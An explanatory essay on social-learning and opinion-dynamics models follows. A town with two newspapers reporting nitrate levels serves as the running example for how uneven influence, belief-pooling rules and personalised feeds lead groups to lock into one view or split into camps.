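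The speed of convergence makes the agnostic reading even harder to defend. When the two outlets have equal influence, the log-odds on 25 against either outlet's figure rise by 0.5 a round. A resident who hears both therefore becomes certain of this compromise as quickly as a resident who hears only the Courier becomes certain of 20.

She could also be badly wrong. If one outlet measures honestly and the other invents its readings, the level is either 20 or 30, and the compromise is the only one of the three figures that cannot be right. A resident who plotted the readings would see two clusters, centred on 20 and 30, and might suspect a problem with one of the laboratories. The receiver in the model never makes that check. She picks whichever of the three figures fits best, even though none fits well.

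The compromise is sometimes sensible. If the outlets sample different wells and the town drinks a blend, 25 may be close to the truth. But the model gives the same result whether or not the compromise is sensible, so a community's moderate position doesn't show that it has weighed its sources well.

Matta and colleagues describe the effect as specific to networks with one-way sources, which seems too narrow. In lecture slides on social learning, Matta shows the same effect before introducing one-way sources. Half the members' data in that network support one hypothesis and half another, but everyone agrees on a third view. Averaging logarithms produces this compromise and can do so wherever the influences are balanced.

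### The threshold depends on the options

The cut-off of 0.75 applies to three evenly spaced options. If residents consider only 20 and 30, it falls to 0.5. So at an influence of 0.7, with the same connections and evidence, the town adopts the Courier's figure if those are the only two options, but the compromise if 25 is also an option.

The cut-off rises further when the options are more closely spaced. The receiver picks the option nearest to 30 − 10x, where x is the Courier's influence, so the cut-off for adopting the Courier's exact figure is 0.875 with five evenly spaced options from 20 to 30, and 0.95 with eleven. With eleven options, the town considers every whole number, and a Courier influence of 0.9 leads it to settle on 21 milligrams. Each additional tenth of influence for the Gazette then raises that figure by one milligram.

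So strict blindness, where the minority source has no effect on the settled view, depends on coarse choices, such as whether to drink the water or which candidate to vote for. On a question of degree, the Gazette can shift the answer even if the town doesn't adopt its position. The same weights can also produce blindness on one question and not on another. For example, if a town settles on 21 milligrams, the Gazette has influenced its estimate, but if the legal limit is 25, the town still concludes that the water is within the limit, as it would have without the Gazette.

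### Working out who dominates from what people believe

An observer who knows only a resident's settled view can infer only a range for the Courier's influence on that resident. That influence must be above 0.75 if the resident is certain of 20, and between 0.25 and 0.75 if the resident is certain of 25.

As in the two-sided dispute, how fast she abandons the other views is much more informative. If her log-odds on 20 against 25 rise by 0.3 a round, x must be 0.9. The usual methods for finding connections in a network look for correlation between two members' data streams. *Learning Graph Influence from Social Interactions* stresses that only the receiver's beliefs are needed here, not data from the sources. The observer learns each source group's total influence on the receiver but not which friends it passed through.

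There must be at least as many hypotheses as source groups because the observer needs enough equations to solve for each group's influence. With H hypotheses, the observer sees how fast the receiver abandons each of the H − 1 that she rejects, and each speed gives one equation. The influences must also sum to 1, which gives one more. These H equations can determine at most H unknown influences.

Having enough hypotheses may not be sufficient. Suppose a third outlet, the Bulletin, reports readings that average 25. The Courier, the Gazette and the Bulletin have influences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 on one resident, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 on another. The weighted average of the readings is 25 for both residents, so both become certain of 25, and their log-odds rise at the same rate of 0.5 a round. The observer cannot tell the resident who mostly follows the Bulletin from the one who mostly follows the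 two outlets with more extreme readings. Matta and colleagues prove that this problem always arises with bell-curve data when all the sources interpret their readings in the same way. The observer can then learn only the weighted average from the beliefs. Because the influences must sum to 1, this is enough to separate two source groups, but no more than two, even with extra hypotheses.

The sources therefore have to differ in their statistics. If each outlet expected slightly different readings at each nitrate level, the residents' beliefs would depend slightly on which outlet had informed them. Matta and colleagues prove that with enough hypotheses and no rigid pattern in the divergences, the influences can be recovered in almost every case. They demonstrated this with three source groups that drew data from the same distribution but had expectations that differed by small random amounts,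 typically about 0.14 of a standard deviation. Given enough rounds, the estimated influences converged on the true ones.

In many of these cases, however, the calculation is fragile. The observer's knowledge of the divergences will contain errors, and the method magnifies them when the sources are nearly alike. Matta and colleagues tested the effect of such errors in an easy case, with two clearly different source groups whose influences were 0.59 and 0.41. They ran 1,000 trials at each level of error and found the estimates stable. This is weak evidence that the estimates would be stable for sources that are more alike, such as three newspapers with similar standards.

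A group is also hardest to diagnose from its opinions after it has locked in. After 100 rounds, a resident under a Courier influence of 0.8 gives the compromise a probability of about 1 in 20,000, and one under an influence of 0.9 gives it about 1 in 10 trillion. The observer needs to know that difference, but no survey could detect it because both residents would say they were sure.

### Later attempts to find who drives a group

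Later researchers dropped some of these requirements. *Explainability and Graph Learning from Social Interactions* (2022) sets out to recover every connection weight in a hidden network from the beliefs that its members exchange. *Discovering Influencers in Opinion Formation over Social Graphs* (Shumovskaia, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2022) also estimates how informative each member is, so the observer no longer needs to know the divergences in advance. It defines a member's influence as the member's centrality in the network multiplied by how well the member's own data distinguish the true hypothesis from the false ones, so a member who is low on either measure has little influence.

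Shumovskaia and colleagues tried the method on three groups of 20, 26 and 28 Twitter users, built around Elon Musk, the journalist Maggie Haberman and the columnist Ben Shapiro. A language model rated how positive each post was about cryptocurrency, in Musk's group, or about the sitting US president, in the other two. The researchers treated these ratings as beliefs, and their algorithm identified the celebrity as the most influential member in each group.

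This is a weak test, because they chose the celebrities for their expected influence and filled the groups with much less popular accounts. The people with the most followers inside each group were also the most central, so counting followers would have found the same people. Nobody knows how much attention these users gave one another. The method also assumes that influence can travel from any member to any other, which excludes pure one-way sources like the Courier.

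*Detection of Malicious Agents in Social Learning* (2024) describes a related method that estimates which hypothesis each member's own data support, rather than the opinion the member has absorbed from others. In principle, such a method could show that some residents of a unanimous town have tap test results that contradict the shared opinion.

Papachristou and Kleinberg (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Consensus Disparity in Social and Information Networks*, study a concern close to group blindness, that a community can look harmonious while its consensus depends on one group. In their model, each person has a fixed private opinion and keeps averaging it with their neighbours' expressed opinions. They split everyone's final opinions into the parts that come from each of two groups' private opinions, and define *consensus disparity* as the squared distance between those parts. For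 a network of American political blogs from 2004, with liberal and conservative blogs holding opposite private opinions, they calculated a polarisation of only 0.1 but a disparity of 1, the maximum. If the platform mislabelled a tenth of the blogs, the disparity would still be about six times the polarisation.

Papachristou and Kleinberg's numbers do not support their conclusion that one ideological group dominates the consensus. When two groups hold equal and opposite private opinions, the disparity is 1 in any network. Take two friends whose private opinions are +1 and −1 and who talk so much that both end up near 0. The first friend's opinion contributes about +0.5 to each result and the second's about −0.5, so the gap between the contributions is 1, although neither friend dominates. Links in this model are also equally strong in both directions, so the average final opinion equals the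 average private opinion, and no group can pull the average by more than its size warrants.

High disparity shows that the consensus would move a long way if one group's opinions dropped out, and polarisation scores do not measure this. Finding out whether the Courier dominates the town requires a measure that allows influence to run in one direction, as the calculation of aggregate influence does. Such a measure needs either the connection weights or a record of beliefs from before everyone became certain.

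## When the minority source still gets through

So far, the town has gone blind to the Gazette under log-linear combination, in which residents average the logarithms of one another's probabilities. If they take the ordinary weighted average of the probabilities instead, the same uneven connections have a different result.

### A tenth of the influence, a tenth of the belief

Salami, Ying and Sayed (2016), in *Social Learning over Weakly-Connected Graphs*, studied one-way sources under this second rule, *linear combination*. Each receiver first applies Bayes' rule to her own evidence, as before, and then averages the probabilities she hears. The sources become certain of whatever their own data support. If the receivers' own evidence cannot tell the rival views apart, each receiver's belief settles at

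belief in θ = Σ (aggregate influence of source × source's final belief in θ)

With influences of 0.9 for the Courier and 0.1 for the Gazette, a resident's belief settles at 0.9 for "safe" and 0.1 for "contaminated". Under the log-linear rule, with the equally informative outlets of the earlier example, each round nearly doubles her odds on "safe", so twenty rounds multiply them by about 600,000.

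The two rules give substantially different results only when the outlets are very confident. The table shows what a resident would believe if she merged the outlets' opinions once, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

| Probability each outlet gives its own view | Her belief in "contaminated", linear | Log-linear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 0.9999 | 0.10 | 0.0006 |
| 0.999999 | 0.10 | 0.00002 |

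An ordinary average cannot fall below a tenth of the Gazette's probability, however low the Courier's is. A geometric mean can, because one probability close to zero makes the whole product small.

Whether the town is still blind under the linear rule depends on what it has to decide. Every resident would call the water "safe" under either rule. But the linear rule leaves them with a 10 per cent chance of contamination, so the Gazette still gives careful people a good reason to boil the water for a baby. They would not have a good reason at the 1 in 50,000 chance they get from the other rule.

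Linear combination also leaves the receivers disagreeing. In a simulated network with two groups of sources, Salami and colleagues found that three receivers settled at beliefs of about 0.55, 0.65 and 0.78 in the first group's view, each equal to that group's influence on the receiver. Under the log-linear rule with equally strong evidence, all three would have become certain of that view.

The minority source's minimum share of influence is also its maximum. Once both outlets are certain, the quality of their evidence no longer affects the linear formula's result, so the Gazette would still get only its tenth even if its laboratory were far better.

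### Nine times the evidence

Under log-linear combination, better evidence can win the whole town over. Suppose the Courier's data fit "safe" perfectly and have a divergence of d_C from "contaminated", while the Gazette's fit "contaminated" perfectly and have a divergence of d_G from "safe". The theorem of Matta and colleagues picks the hypothesis with the smaller influence-weighted divergence:

D("safe") = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × d_G = 0.1 d_G

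D("contaminated") = 0.9 × d_C + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 d_C

"Contaminated" wins if 0.9 d_C is less than 0.1 d_G, that is, if d_G is more than nine times d_C. For any other split, the minority source needs an advantage greater than the ratio of the two influences.

How hard that is depends on how good the Courier's evidence is. If 60 per cent of the Courier's water tests give the result it reports as typical, the test's divergence is 0.2 × log 1.5, or about 0.08. A Gazette test with a figure of 80 per cent has a divergence of 0.83, about ten times as much, so the town concludes that the water is contaminated. But if the Courier's figure is also 80 per cent, the Gazette needs a test that errs less than about once in 1,800 samples. It could instead run more than nine independent tests for each of the Courier's, because the divergences of independent tests add up.

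Under this rule, a source's effect depends on its confidence as well as its accuracy, because receivers take in the source's own reading of its data. An outlet with a 60 per cent accurate test that treats it as 99 per cent accurate adds an average of 0.2 × log 99, or about 0.92, to the log-odds per round. That is eleven times what it would add if it judged the test's accuracy correctly. Even with a tenth of the Courier's influence, it would outweigh a Courier that used the same test and judged it correctly.

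Interpretations of the evidence can also spread. In *Contagious Misinterpretations* (Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026), people pool both their beliefs and their ideas of what each hypothesis predicts. For example, someone who thinks an effective vaccine should keep almost every vaccinated person out of hospital may interpret a vaccination campaign's good results as failure. People's interpretations converge on one close to that of the most influential people, and nobody in the model corrects it against the data. A population can then agree on a hypothesis that it would have rejected had people shared only their beliefs. Everyone in this model can influence everyone else, so it does not directly describe one-way outlets. But it suggests how a minority source with excellent evidence might still fail to persuade people. If the Courier convinces the town that contaminated water would make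 people ill within a day, residents may give little weight to a laboratory report of contamination when nobody has fallen ill.

### What a resident's own tests can do

In the log-linear model, a receiver's own evidence eventually stops affecting her belief. Under the linear rule it can continue to affect her belief, in which case the sources no longer fully control it. In an example from Salami and colleagues, one receiver puts weights of 0.1 and 0.2 on two sources and 0.7 on her own running opinion. If her private signals do not distinguish between the rival states, her belief settles at one third for the first source's state and two thirds for the second's. If the signals point to a third state, her belief never settles. A settled belief would have to stay the same whichever of two possible signals arrived next, and no probabilities that add up to 1 meet that condition.

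In the town example, a resident gives the Courier 0.45 of her attention, the Gazette 0.05 and her own running opinion 0.5, and both outlets are certain. Each round she tests her tap with the test from the earlier example, in which a dirty result multiplies the odds on "contaminated" by four. A long run of clean results lowers her belief in contamination from 0.1 to 0.06, and a long run of dirty ones raises it to 0.42, which is still below one half. If she instead gives her own opinion 0.8 and divides the rest between the outlets in the same nine-to-one ratio, a long run of dirty results raises her belief to 0.76, but a single clean result then lowers it to 0.38.

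Salami and colleagues add a *self-awareness factor*, γ, to describe how far people act on a new observation. The receiver gives a weight of 1 − γ to her previous belief and γ to the Bayesian update. The name is a little misleading, because when γ is small, the sources control her belief. The researchers prove that her belief eventually stays within a band around the value set by influence, and that the band narrows in proportion to γ. For the resident who puts 0.5 on her own opinion, the band extends 2γ on either side, so a γ of 0.01 keeps her belief in contamination between 0.08 and 0.12 whatever she sees from her tap. The guarantee is loose at larger values of γ. In their simulation with a γ of 0.1, the receivers' beliefs stayed around the values set by influence, although the theorem's bound for one of them was 0.46 on either side.

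### Beliefs that the sources cannot produce

Conversation among receivers limits the sources in another way. In *Belief Control Strategies for Interactions over Weakly-Connected Graphs*, Salami, Ying and Sayed (2018) fixed how much the receivers listen to one another and worked out, for the linear rule, which final beliefs the sources could produce under any choice of source weights.

In one of the paper's networks, the sources want three receivers to hold beliefs of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3 in some view. The second receiver gives 0.3 of her attention to the first, 0.2 to her own opinion and 0.2 to the third. If all three held their target beliefs, these weights alone would bring her belief to 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.34. The sources can only add to that, so her target of 0.2 is unattainable. Targets of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.75 are attainable in the same network.

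In general, for every view that a source promotes, a receiver's target must be at least what her neighbours' targets already give her. If she has no direct link to a source, the two must be equal. A belief that everyone shares easily meets this condition, since it is enough for each receiver to hear either all the sources or none of them. Talking to neighbours therefore makes it hard for sources to divide a community but does little to stop them from leading everyone to the same belief, which is the outcome that a town worried about lock-in wants to prevent.

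Receivers, rather than the sources, set these weights by deciding whom to trust. Salami and colleagues reply that advertising and reputation can shift trust. This is plausible, but sources could hardly shift it as precisely as the calculations assume.

### Short messages and sudden lock-in

Both rules assume that residents tell each other exact probabilities rather than just "it's safe". *Messaging strategies and the emergence of echo chambers in collective decision-making* (Kong, Leonard and Hein, 2026) shows that this difference can determine whether a group locks in.

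In their main simulations, 512 agents track a state of the world that flips between +1 and −1. Each agent makes a noisy observation of it and combines this with messages from about eight others:

estimate = (own observation + ω × sum of messages) / (1 + ω × number of messages)

The *social weight*, ω, is the weight an agent gives one message relative to its own observation. Kong and colleagues compared four ways of communicating. In the first three, agents shared their raw observations, their full estimates, or only a rounded estimate such as +1 or −1. In the fourth, they shared full estimates but attended only to the few strongest.

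In all four versions, a little social weight improved accuracy by averaging out noise, but too much reduced accuracy. The decline was gradual when agents shared raw observations or full estimates. With rounded messages or limited attention, accuracy collapsed past a critical weight and eventually fell below what the agents would have achieved by ignoring each other. Group accuracy can therefore be extremely sensitive to how much people rely on others. The critical weight varies with the network and how often the world changes.

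Suppose ω is 4, an agent's eight neighbours all report +1, and the world has just flipped to −1. The neighbours' weighted messages add up to 32, so the agent will change its mind only after an observation below −32. At the noise level in Kong and colleagues' theoretical analysis, that is about fourteen standard deviations from the mean. Every agent is in the same position, so the group stays wrong. If the agents shared full estimates at the same social weight, the average estimate would start to move at once and cross zero after about 23 steps.

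This lock-in does not require a dominant source, and it occurs even when everyone can hear everyone else. Finer messages and occasional checks on results both weaken it. Kong and colleagues let each agent find out, with a probability of 1 in 5,000 at each step, whether its latest choice was right. An agent that was wrong switched between listening to others and ignoring them. The group escaped lock-in, but its accuracy at the best social weight was slightly lower. The agents that still listened eventually sent better information than those that had stopped, because their neighbours' messages had become useful.

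In the main version of the model, agents keep no record of past observations. People do remember, which may make them less likely to get stuck in a filter bubble. But if they mostly remember what others told them, memory may make it harder for them to get out.

### How quickly a settled view can reverse

Suppose the town's feed changes after 100 rounds, so that a resident now gives 0.45 of her attention to the Gazette, 0.05 to the Courier, and still 0.5 to her own running opinion. In the basic log-linear model, with equally informative outlets, her odds on "safe" have passed 10²⁸ to 1 by the time of the change. One round later she leans slightly towards "contaminated", and after two she is practically certain of it.

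She can change her mind so quickly because the outlets hold the accumulated evidence. The Gazette's estimate has grown more certain all along, and its 100 rounds of results reach her as soon as she listens to it. In this model, lock-in comes from the current weights, so restoring their balance ends it almost at once.

Few people change their minds like that. A resident who tallies the evidence herself would be much slower. If each Courier item doubles her odds and each Gazette item halves them, 100 items in a nine-to-one mix leave her with eighty net doublings, and she needs another 100 items in the opposite mix to return to even odds. Reversal is also slow if audiences influence the outlets even slightly, because the Gazette itself eventually shifts to "safe".

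Adaptive rules shorten the delay by discounting old beliefs. Carpentiero, Bordignon and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Adaptive Social Learning*, use a log-linear rule in which each agent raises her previous probabilities to the power 1 − δ before adding new evidence. This shrinks her old log-odds by a fraction δ every round. If the net evidence adds 0.665 to her log-odds each round, as in the nine-to-one town, and δ is 0.1, her log-odds level off at 6.65, or about 770 to 1. If the evidence then reverses with equal strength, she returns to even odds after about 7 rounds, compared with about 69 when δ is 0.01. Once her log-odds have levelled off, this recovery time doesn't depend on how many years she had been sure.

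The method is *doubly* adaptive because the agents also keep using labelled examples to relearn what the data look like under each hypothesis. Carpentiero and colleagues prove that each agent's chance of picking the wrong hypothesis falls to a low level but not to zero. The more heavily the agents discount, the faster they react and the more often random noise misleads them. The proof covers networks in which every agent can influence every other, and it assumes that the pooled evidence favours the truth.

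Discounting does not help a minority source get through while the weights stay uneven. The resident still favours "safe" at 770 to 1, because the same weighted sum of evidence determines which way she leans. Discounting only lets her change her mind sooner if the weights become more even.

### Sources that never change their minds

Other researchers leave evidence out of the model and give some members fixed opinions. In the *voter model*, each person repeatedly adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* (2018) traces adding stubborn agents, who influence others' opinions but never change their own, to a 2003 paper by Mobilia. It also describes work by Yildiz and colleagues (2013) on where to place such agents for the greatest effect.

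Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2020), in *On the Impact of Random Actions on Opinion Dynamics*, prove that when there is a single stubborn agent, everyone converges to that agent's opinion, both when people average opinions and when they express a random yes or no. Adding a second stubborn agent with an opposing opinion changes this. *The Effect of Exogenous Inputs and Defiant Agents on Opinion Dynamics* (2012) reports that earlier work had shown that stubborn agents prevent consensus in the voter model, a result that can only apply where those agents disagree with each other.

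In the long run, the share of time a resident in the voter model holds an outlet's view equals that outlet's aggregate influence. She copied her current opinion from someone who copied it from someone else, and one time in ten the chain leads back to the Gazette. So on any given day about a tenth of the town thinks the water is contaminated, but the people who think so keep changing. Acemoglu and colleagues studied a related model in which people average their opinions when they meet, and found that stubborn agents with different views keep everyone else's opinions fluctuating.

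A small change to the copying rule brings back something very like lock-in. *Voter and Majority Dynamics with Biased and Stubborn Agents* (2020) analyses people who sample two others and switch only if both disagree with them. Suppose 9 per cent of a large town always holds the Courier's view and 1 per cent always holds the Gazette's. If the rest start out mostly agreeing with the Courier, only about one in 10,000 of them will hold the Gazette's view at any time. If they start out mostly agreeing with the Gazette, about 99 per cent of them will hold its view, even though the Courier has nine times as many stubborn supporters. These residents can still switch in either direction, so neither state is strictly permanent, but a minority source that starts with most of the town's support can keep it for a very long time.

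Members of the community can also play the role of the outlets. *A minimalistic model of bias, polarization and misinformation in social networks* (Sikder, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes a network in which most people accept every item their neighbours pass on. A minority rejects some of the items that contradict its current opinion, replaces them with agreeable ones and passes those on. In the long run, only the views of this biased minority determine the outcome, and the honest evidence everyone began with no longer has any effect. If nine tenths of the biased members end up on one side, about nine tenths of the items that unbiased members have collected support that side. Each unbiased member sides with the majority of their items, so they all reach the same verdict, even though about a tenth of those items support the other side.

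Sikder and colleagues also see a weakness in models with fully stubborn agents, because the disagreement disappears in the long run if those agents accept even a negligible amount of influence. Real outlets do accept some influence, so the permanent disagreement in these models may in practice be a very slow drift towards consensus.

### Two opposed outlets and a fixed private opinion

In the *Friedkin-Johnsen model*, everyone is somewhat stubborn because each person always includes a fixed private opinion in their average, as in Papachristou and Kleinberg's model. In *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model*, Out, Tu and colleagues (2024) add two outlets on opposite sides of the average opinion and let each person follow exactly one.

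When everyone has the same number of neighbours, the average opinion is multiplied by

1 + γ (2α − 1) × b / (b + 1)

Here α is the stronger outlet's share of the audience, γ is the distance of each outlet from the average opinion, as a fraction of that average, and b is the weight a person gives her outlet relative to her private opinion. Suppose opinions run from 0 to 1 and average 0.5, the Courier stands at 0.6 and the other outlet at 0.4, b is 5, and the Courier has 90 per cent of the audience. The average then rises to about 0.57. With equal audiences it stays at 0.5, although followers of the two outlets still end up with different opinions.

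Out and colleagues then repeat the process. After each period, people adopt their expressed opinions as their new private ones, and the outlets move to 20 per cent above and below the new average. In the example, the Courier reaches the end of the scale after a little over four periods, by which time the average is above 0.8. Out and colleagues conclude that even a tiny lead in audience is enough to radicalise a network. This is true, but a tiny lead works slowly. With 51 per cent of the audience, the Courier would need about 150 periods to get there.

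The runaway happens only if the outlets move. If they stayed at 0.6 and 0.4, the average would settle at 0.58, the average of their positions weighted by audience. The Courier has more influence because its audience is larger, but the extremism comes from it staying ahead of its readers.

An outlet also has much more influence if it doesn't adjust its opinion to match others'. Out and colleagues prove that a lone outlet that averages opinions like everyone else can raise the total by a factor of at most 1 + (1 + γ)/n among n people. In a town of 10,000, that is an increase of about 0.01 per cent. A stubborn outlet followed by everyone would raise the total by 17 per cent in the first period.

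### Which rule describes people

The same nine-to-one advantage leads to very different towns:

| How people combine opinions | What the Gazette keeps | Type of outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Log-linear, equal evidence | A belief that shrinks towards zero | Winner takes all |
| Linear, no useful private evidence | A tenth of each resident's belief | Proportional |
| Voter model | Each resident for a tenth of the time | Proportional, with lasting disagreement |
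| Switching only when two others disagree | Almost nobody, or almost everybody | Winner takes nearly all, depending on the start |
| Friedkin-Johnsen, outlets stay put | A tenth of the pull on the average | Proportional, with lasting disagreement |
| Friedkin-Johnsen, outlets keep moving | Very little | Close to winner takes all |

Uneven connections alone therefore don't make a group blind to the minority source. People must also turn a lopsided mix of information into a one-sided conclusion, either by letting their confidence grow without limit or by passing on verdicts instead of degrees of belief.

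There is a serious argument that the log-linear rule describes how people combine opinions. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides cite work showing that, with some further restrictions, the rule follows from *imperfect recall*: people treat a neighbour's current opinion as a summary of everything she has learned. That sounds like ordinary conversation, but it sounds unrealistic for outlets to express unlimited confidence. If no outlet sounds more than 99 per cent sure, merging the two opinions by the log-linear rule still leaves the resident with a belief of 0.02 in contamination. If the limit is 80 per cent, the choice of rule hardly matters.

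A group more plausibly becomes blind to a minority source when people share only their verdicts. People often keep their doubts to themselves, so a neighbour who hears the same conclusion from eight people cannot tell that each was only 60 per cent convinced. The best guess is that private confidence stays roughly proportional to what people hear, while what they say and do in public tips towards one side. A survey could test this by asking how likely it is that the water is contaminated, since residents who average probabilities would still say about one in ten. Asking "Is the water safe?" would not test it, because nearly every resident would say yes in either case.

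## How personalised feeds create uneven connections in models

In the models so far, residents hear nine Courier items for every Gazette item because the modeller fixed the weights. On a platform, an algorithm learns the weights from each person's past behaviour. The feed then partly shapes the person's opinions and what they do next, which changes the feed again in a *closed loop*.

Such a loop could tilt every resident's feed towards the Courier, which would favour lock-in, or tilt half the feeds towards each outlet and split the town into camps. Most researchers who model the loop worry about camps, but their equations also show when a town ends up with one shared view.

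### The loop, step by step

Gottron and Schwagereit (2016), in *The Impact of the Filter Bubble*, wrote the loop out as a program. Leaving aside the writing and sending of messages, it repeats four steps:

1. Rank the available items by how much the user is likely to want them, and show her the top ones.
2. Record which of them she engages with.
3. Update the estimate of her taste.
4. Rank the next items with the new estimate.

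A small lean can grow quickly in such a loop. Suppose a feed shows a resident ten items a day, of which 55 per cent come from the Courier on the first day. She has no preference and reads everything. Each Courier item she reads multiplies the feed's odds of showing the Courier by 1.1, and each Gazette item divides them by 1.1. On the first day she reads 5.5 Courier items and 4.5 Gazette items on average, so the odds rise by a factor of 1.1. If every day brings exactly the average mix, the Courier's share grows like this:

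| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier's share | 55% | 57% | 61% | 65% | 72% | 79% | 87% | 93% |

The share grows even though her taste has not changed, because the algorithm counts what she read without adjusting for what it showed her. A neighbour whose feed started at 45 per cent would fall to 7 per cent by day eight, so the loop produces a shared bubble only if the residents' feeds lean the same way at the start.

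Gottron and Schwagereit's own algorithms do allow for what the user saw. One of them scores each author by

(messages rated relevant + C) / (messages seen + 2C)

where C is a constant that gives an unknown author a score of one half. Take C as 1, and suppose a user has seen ten messages from one author and five from another. If she rates 80 per cent of each author's messages as relevant, the familiar author scores 0.75 and the other 0.71, so the familiar author stays ahead. If she rates only 20 per cent as relevant, the scores are 0.25 and 0.29, and the less familiar author moves up. Whether an early lead lasts therefore depends on how generous her ratings are.

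In a simulation of 10,000 users, ranking messages by author narrowed people's active contacts more than ranking them by their words. The effect was strongest for well-connected users, probably because the filter shows only the top twenty messages, which may be nearly all that a user with few friends receives. Users' interests never change in this model, so it shows how connections become uneven but not whether beliefs change as a result.

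### Filtering what friends post

In *Modelling opinion dynamics in the age of algorithmic personalisation*, Perra and Rocha (2019) simulated 100,000 users whose opinions respond to their feeds. Each user has a fixed set of friends and one of two opinions, A or B. When a user becomes active, she posts her opinion and then looks at a timeline of up to 20 posts. She adopts each opinion with a probability equal to its share of the timeline, so 14 posts for B and 6 for A give her a 70 per cent chance of holding B.

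The posts come from her previous timeline and everything her friends have posted since. Perra and Rocha compared four ways of choosing them: at random, oldest first, newest first, and posts that match her current opinion first. When A and B started with equal shares, none of these changed the overall split. When A started with 20 per cent, it kept that share under the first three methods. Putting matching posts first reduced it to between 6 and 9 per cent after 500 steps, depending on the network.

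Suppose, for example, that each user sees 20 posts from a pool of 30. If the pool reflects the town's split, it has 6 posts for A and 24 for B. A supporter of B sees 20 posts for B and cannot change her mind. A supporter of A sees all 6 posts for A and 14 for B, so she has a 70 per cent chance of switching. If the pool had 15 posts for each opinion, every user would see 15 that agreed with her and 5 that did not. Each side would then lose a quarter of its supporters to the other, and the split would stay the same.

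Matching can also permanently stop a user from seeing posts for the other side. Once her timeline holds 20 posts for A, those posts go back into her pool and fill her next timeline, leaving no room for posts for B. This probably helps explain why A survived even when it started with only 1 per cent. In this model, when users share an initial lean, a matching feed enlarges the majority, but a small minority remains.

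In networks where a user's friends also tended to be friends with one another, what remained of A gathered in clusters, and neighbourhoods dominated by A became about a hundred times as common as at the start. These clusters gave the minority some protection. A ended with 9 per cent in these networks, compared with 6 per cent in a network with random links. Clusters also formed without a personalised feed, and when timelines held only five posts, random selection produced stronger clusters than matching did.

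### Pushing one opinion to everybody

Perra and Rocha then let the platform replace a tenth of each user's posts with posts for A. A started with 20 per cent and overtook B within about 150 steps. By step 500, nearly everyone held A. The same happened in every network and with every filter.

Two posts in twenty are enough to shift the town towards A because nothing favours B. If a share x of the town holds A and timelines are otherwise random, A's share of the posts is 0.1 + 0.9x. Starting from 20 per cent, A rises to 28 per cent after everyone has updated once and reaches a majority after five updates. B loses a tenth of its remaining supporters with each update.

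The platform is a one-way source here. Its connection weight is only 0.1, but its aggregate influence is 1 because all the other posts come from residents who listen only to the platform and each other. The town converges on A only because A reaches everybody and no rival pushes B just as hard. Of all the closed-loop results, this one comes closest to the claim about group blindness.

When the platform replaced only one post in twenty, A generally took longer to win under personalised matching than under random selection, especially where friends formed tight clusters. Filter bubbles can therefore also protect people from a campaign aimed at everyone.

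### A feed that repeats a person's past

De Marzo, Zaccaria and Castellano (2020), in *Emergence of polarization in a voter model with personalized information*, removed the friends' timelines and gave each person a feed that learns only from her own history. At each update, she copies her feed with probability λ and a randomly chosen member of the group with probability 1 − λ. The feed shows opinion A with probability

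P(A) = cⁿ / (1 + cⁿ)

Here n is the number of updates after which she held A minus the number after which she held B. The constant c, which is greater than 1, sets how fast the feed learns. If c is 1.5, the feed shows A 77 per cent of the time when n is 3 and 98 per cent when n is 10.

The outcome depends on whether the majority can win over someone whose feed shows her only the minority view. Let m be the majority's lead, meaning its share of the group minus the minority's share. At an average update, the balance of her history moves towards the majority by

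(1 − λ)m − λ

If this is positive, she holds the majority view more than half the time, and her feed eventually comes to favour that view. The whole group then agrees. For this to happen, the majority's lead must exceed λ / (1 − λ), so once the feed accounts for half of all updates, no lead is large enough.

An evenly divided group can get such a lead only by chance, and chance leads are smaller in larger groups. When the feeds learn very fast, they sort people into two sets after about 1/λ² updates each. By then the lead is at most about 1/(λ²√N) in a group of N people. Setting this equal to the lead required gives the largest group that is likely to reach agreement:

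| Feed's share of updates, λ | Split the majority must exceed | Largest group likely to agree from an even start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56–44 | 810,000 |
| 0.2 | 62.5–37.5 | 10,000 |
| 0.3 | 71–29 | 670 |
| 0.4 | 83–17 | 88 |

De Marzo and colleagues conclude that a group avoids polarisation only if personalised information is weak and the group is small. The limit on size applies to groups that start evenly divided. A large group can also reach consensus if most of its members initially lean the same way. If nine in ten residents favour the Courier when their feeds take shape, its lead is 0.8 whatever the size of the town, and everyone ends up with the Courier's view as long as λ is below 0.44.

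Weak personalisation speeds up agreement. Without a feed, the group drifts to consensus by chance, in a time proportional to its size. With weak personalisation, everyone's feed comes to favour the same opinion and pushes the group steadily towards it.

The camps in this model are loose. At λ = 0.2 in an evenly split group, a person whose feed always shows A holds A only 60 per cent of the time, because she copies other people at four out of five updates. Each feed only repeats its reader's past, so the model has no outside sources. It shows how a group can fix on a view without any evidence, but not how a group can become blind to a minority source like the Gazette.

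Iannelli, De Marzo and Castellano (2022), in *Filter Bubble effect in the multistate voter model*, extended the model to any number of options. The probability that the feed shows option k becomes

c^(times she has held k) / Σ c^(times she has held each option)

Camps persist if the largest option's share exceeds the average share by less than λ / (1 − λ). In simulations with 10,000 people and 10,000 options, consensus still occurred at λ = 0.04 but never at 0.08. The threshold value of λ falls towards zero as the population grows, and Iannelli and colleagues infer that consensus becomes impossible in very large populations.

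This again assumes that no option starts ahead. With ten options and λ = 0.1, their condition implies that an option held by a little over a fifth of the town would be far enough ahead to absorb the rest. With more options, a chance lead is harder to get, but a leading option needs a smaller share of the town.

### An administrator who rearranges attention

Chitra and Musco (2019), in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, made the platform a participant with a goal of its own. Their users average opinions as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, with its fixed private opinions. Once the opinions have settled, a *network administrator* adjusts the weights of the links to reduce disagreement:

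disagreement = Σ (weight of a link × squared difference between the two people's opinions)

The users then settle again, and the administrator makes another adjustment. Each adjustment must keep every person's total interaction the same, and the new network may differ from the original by no more than a fraction ε, calculated from the squares of the changes in weight.

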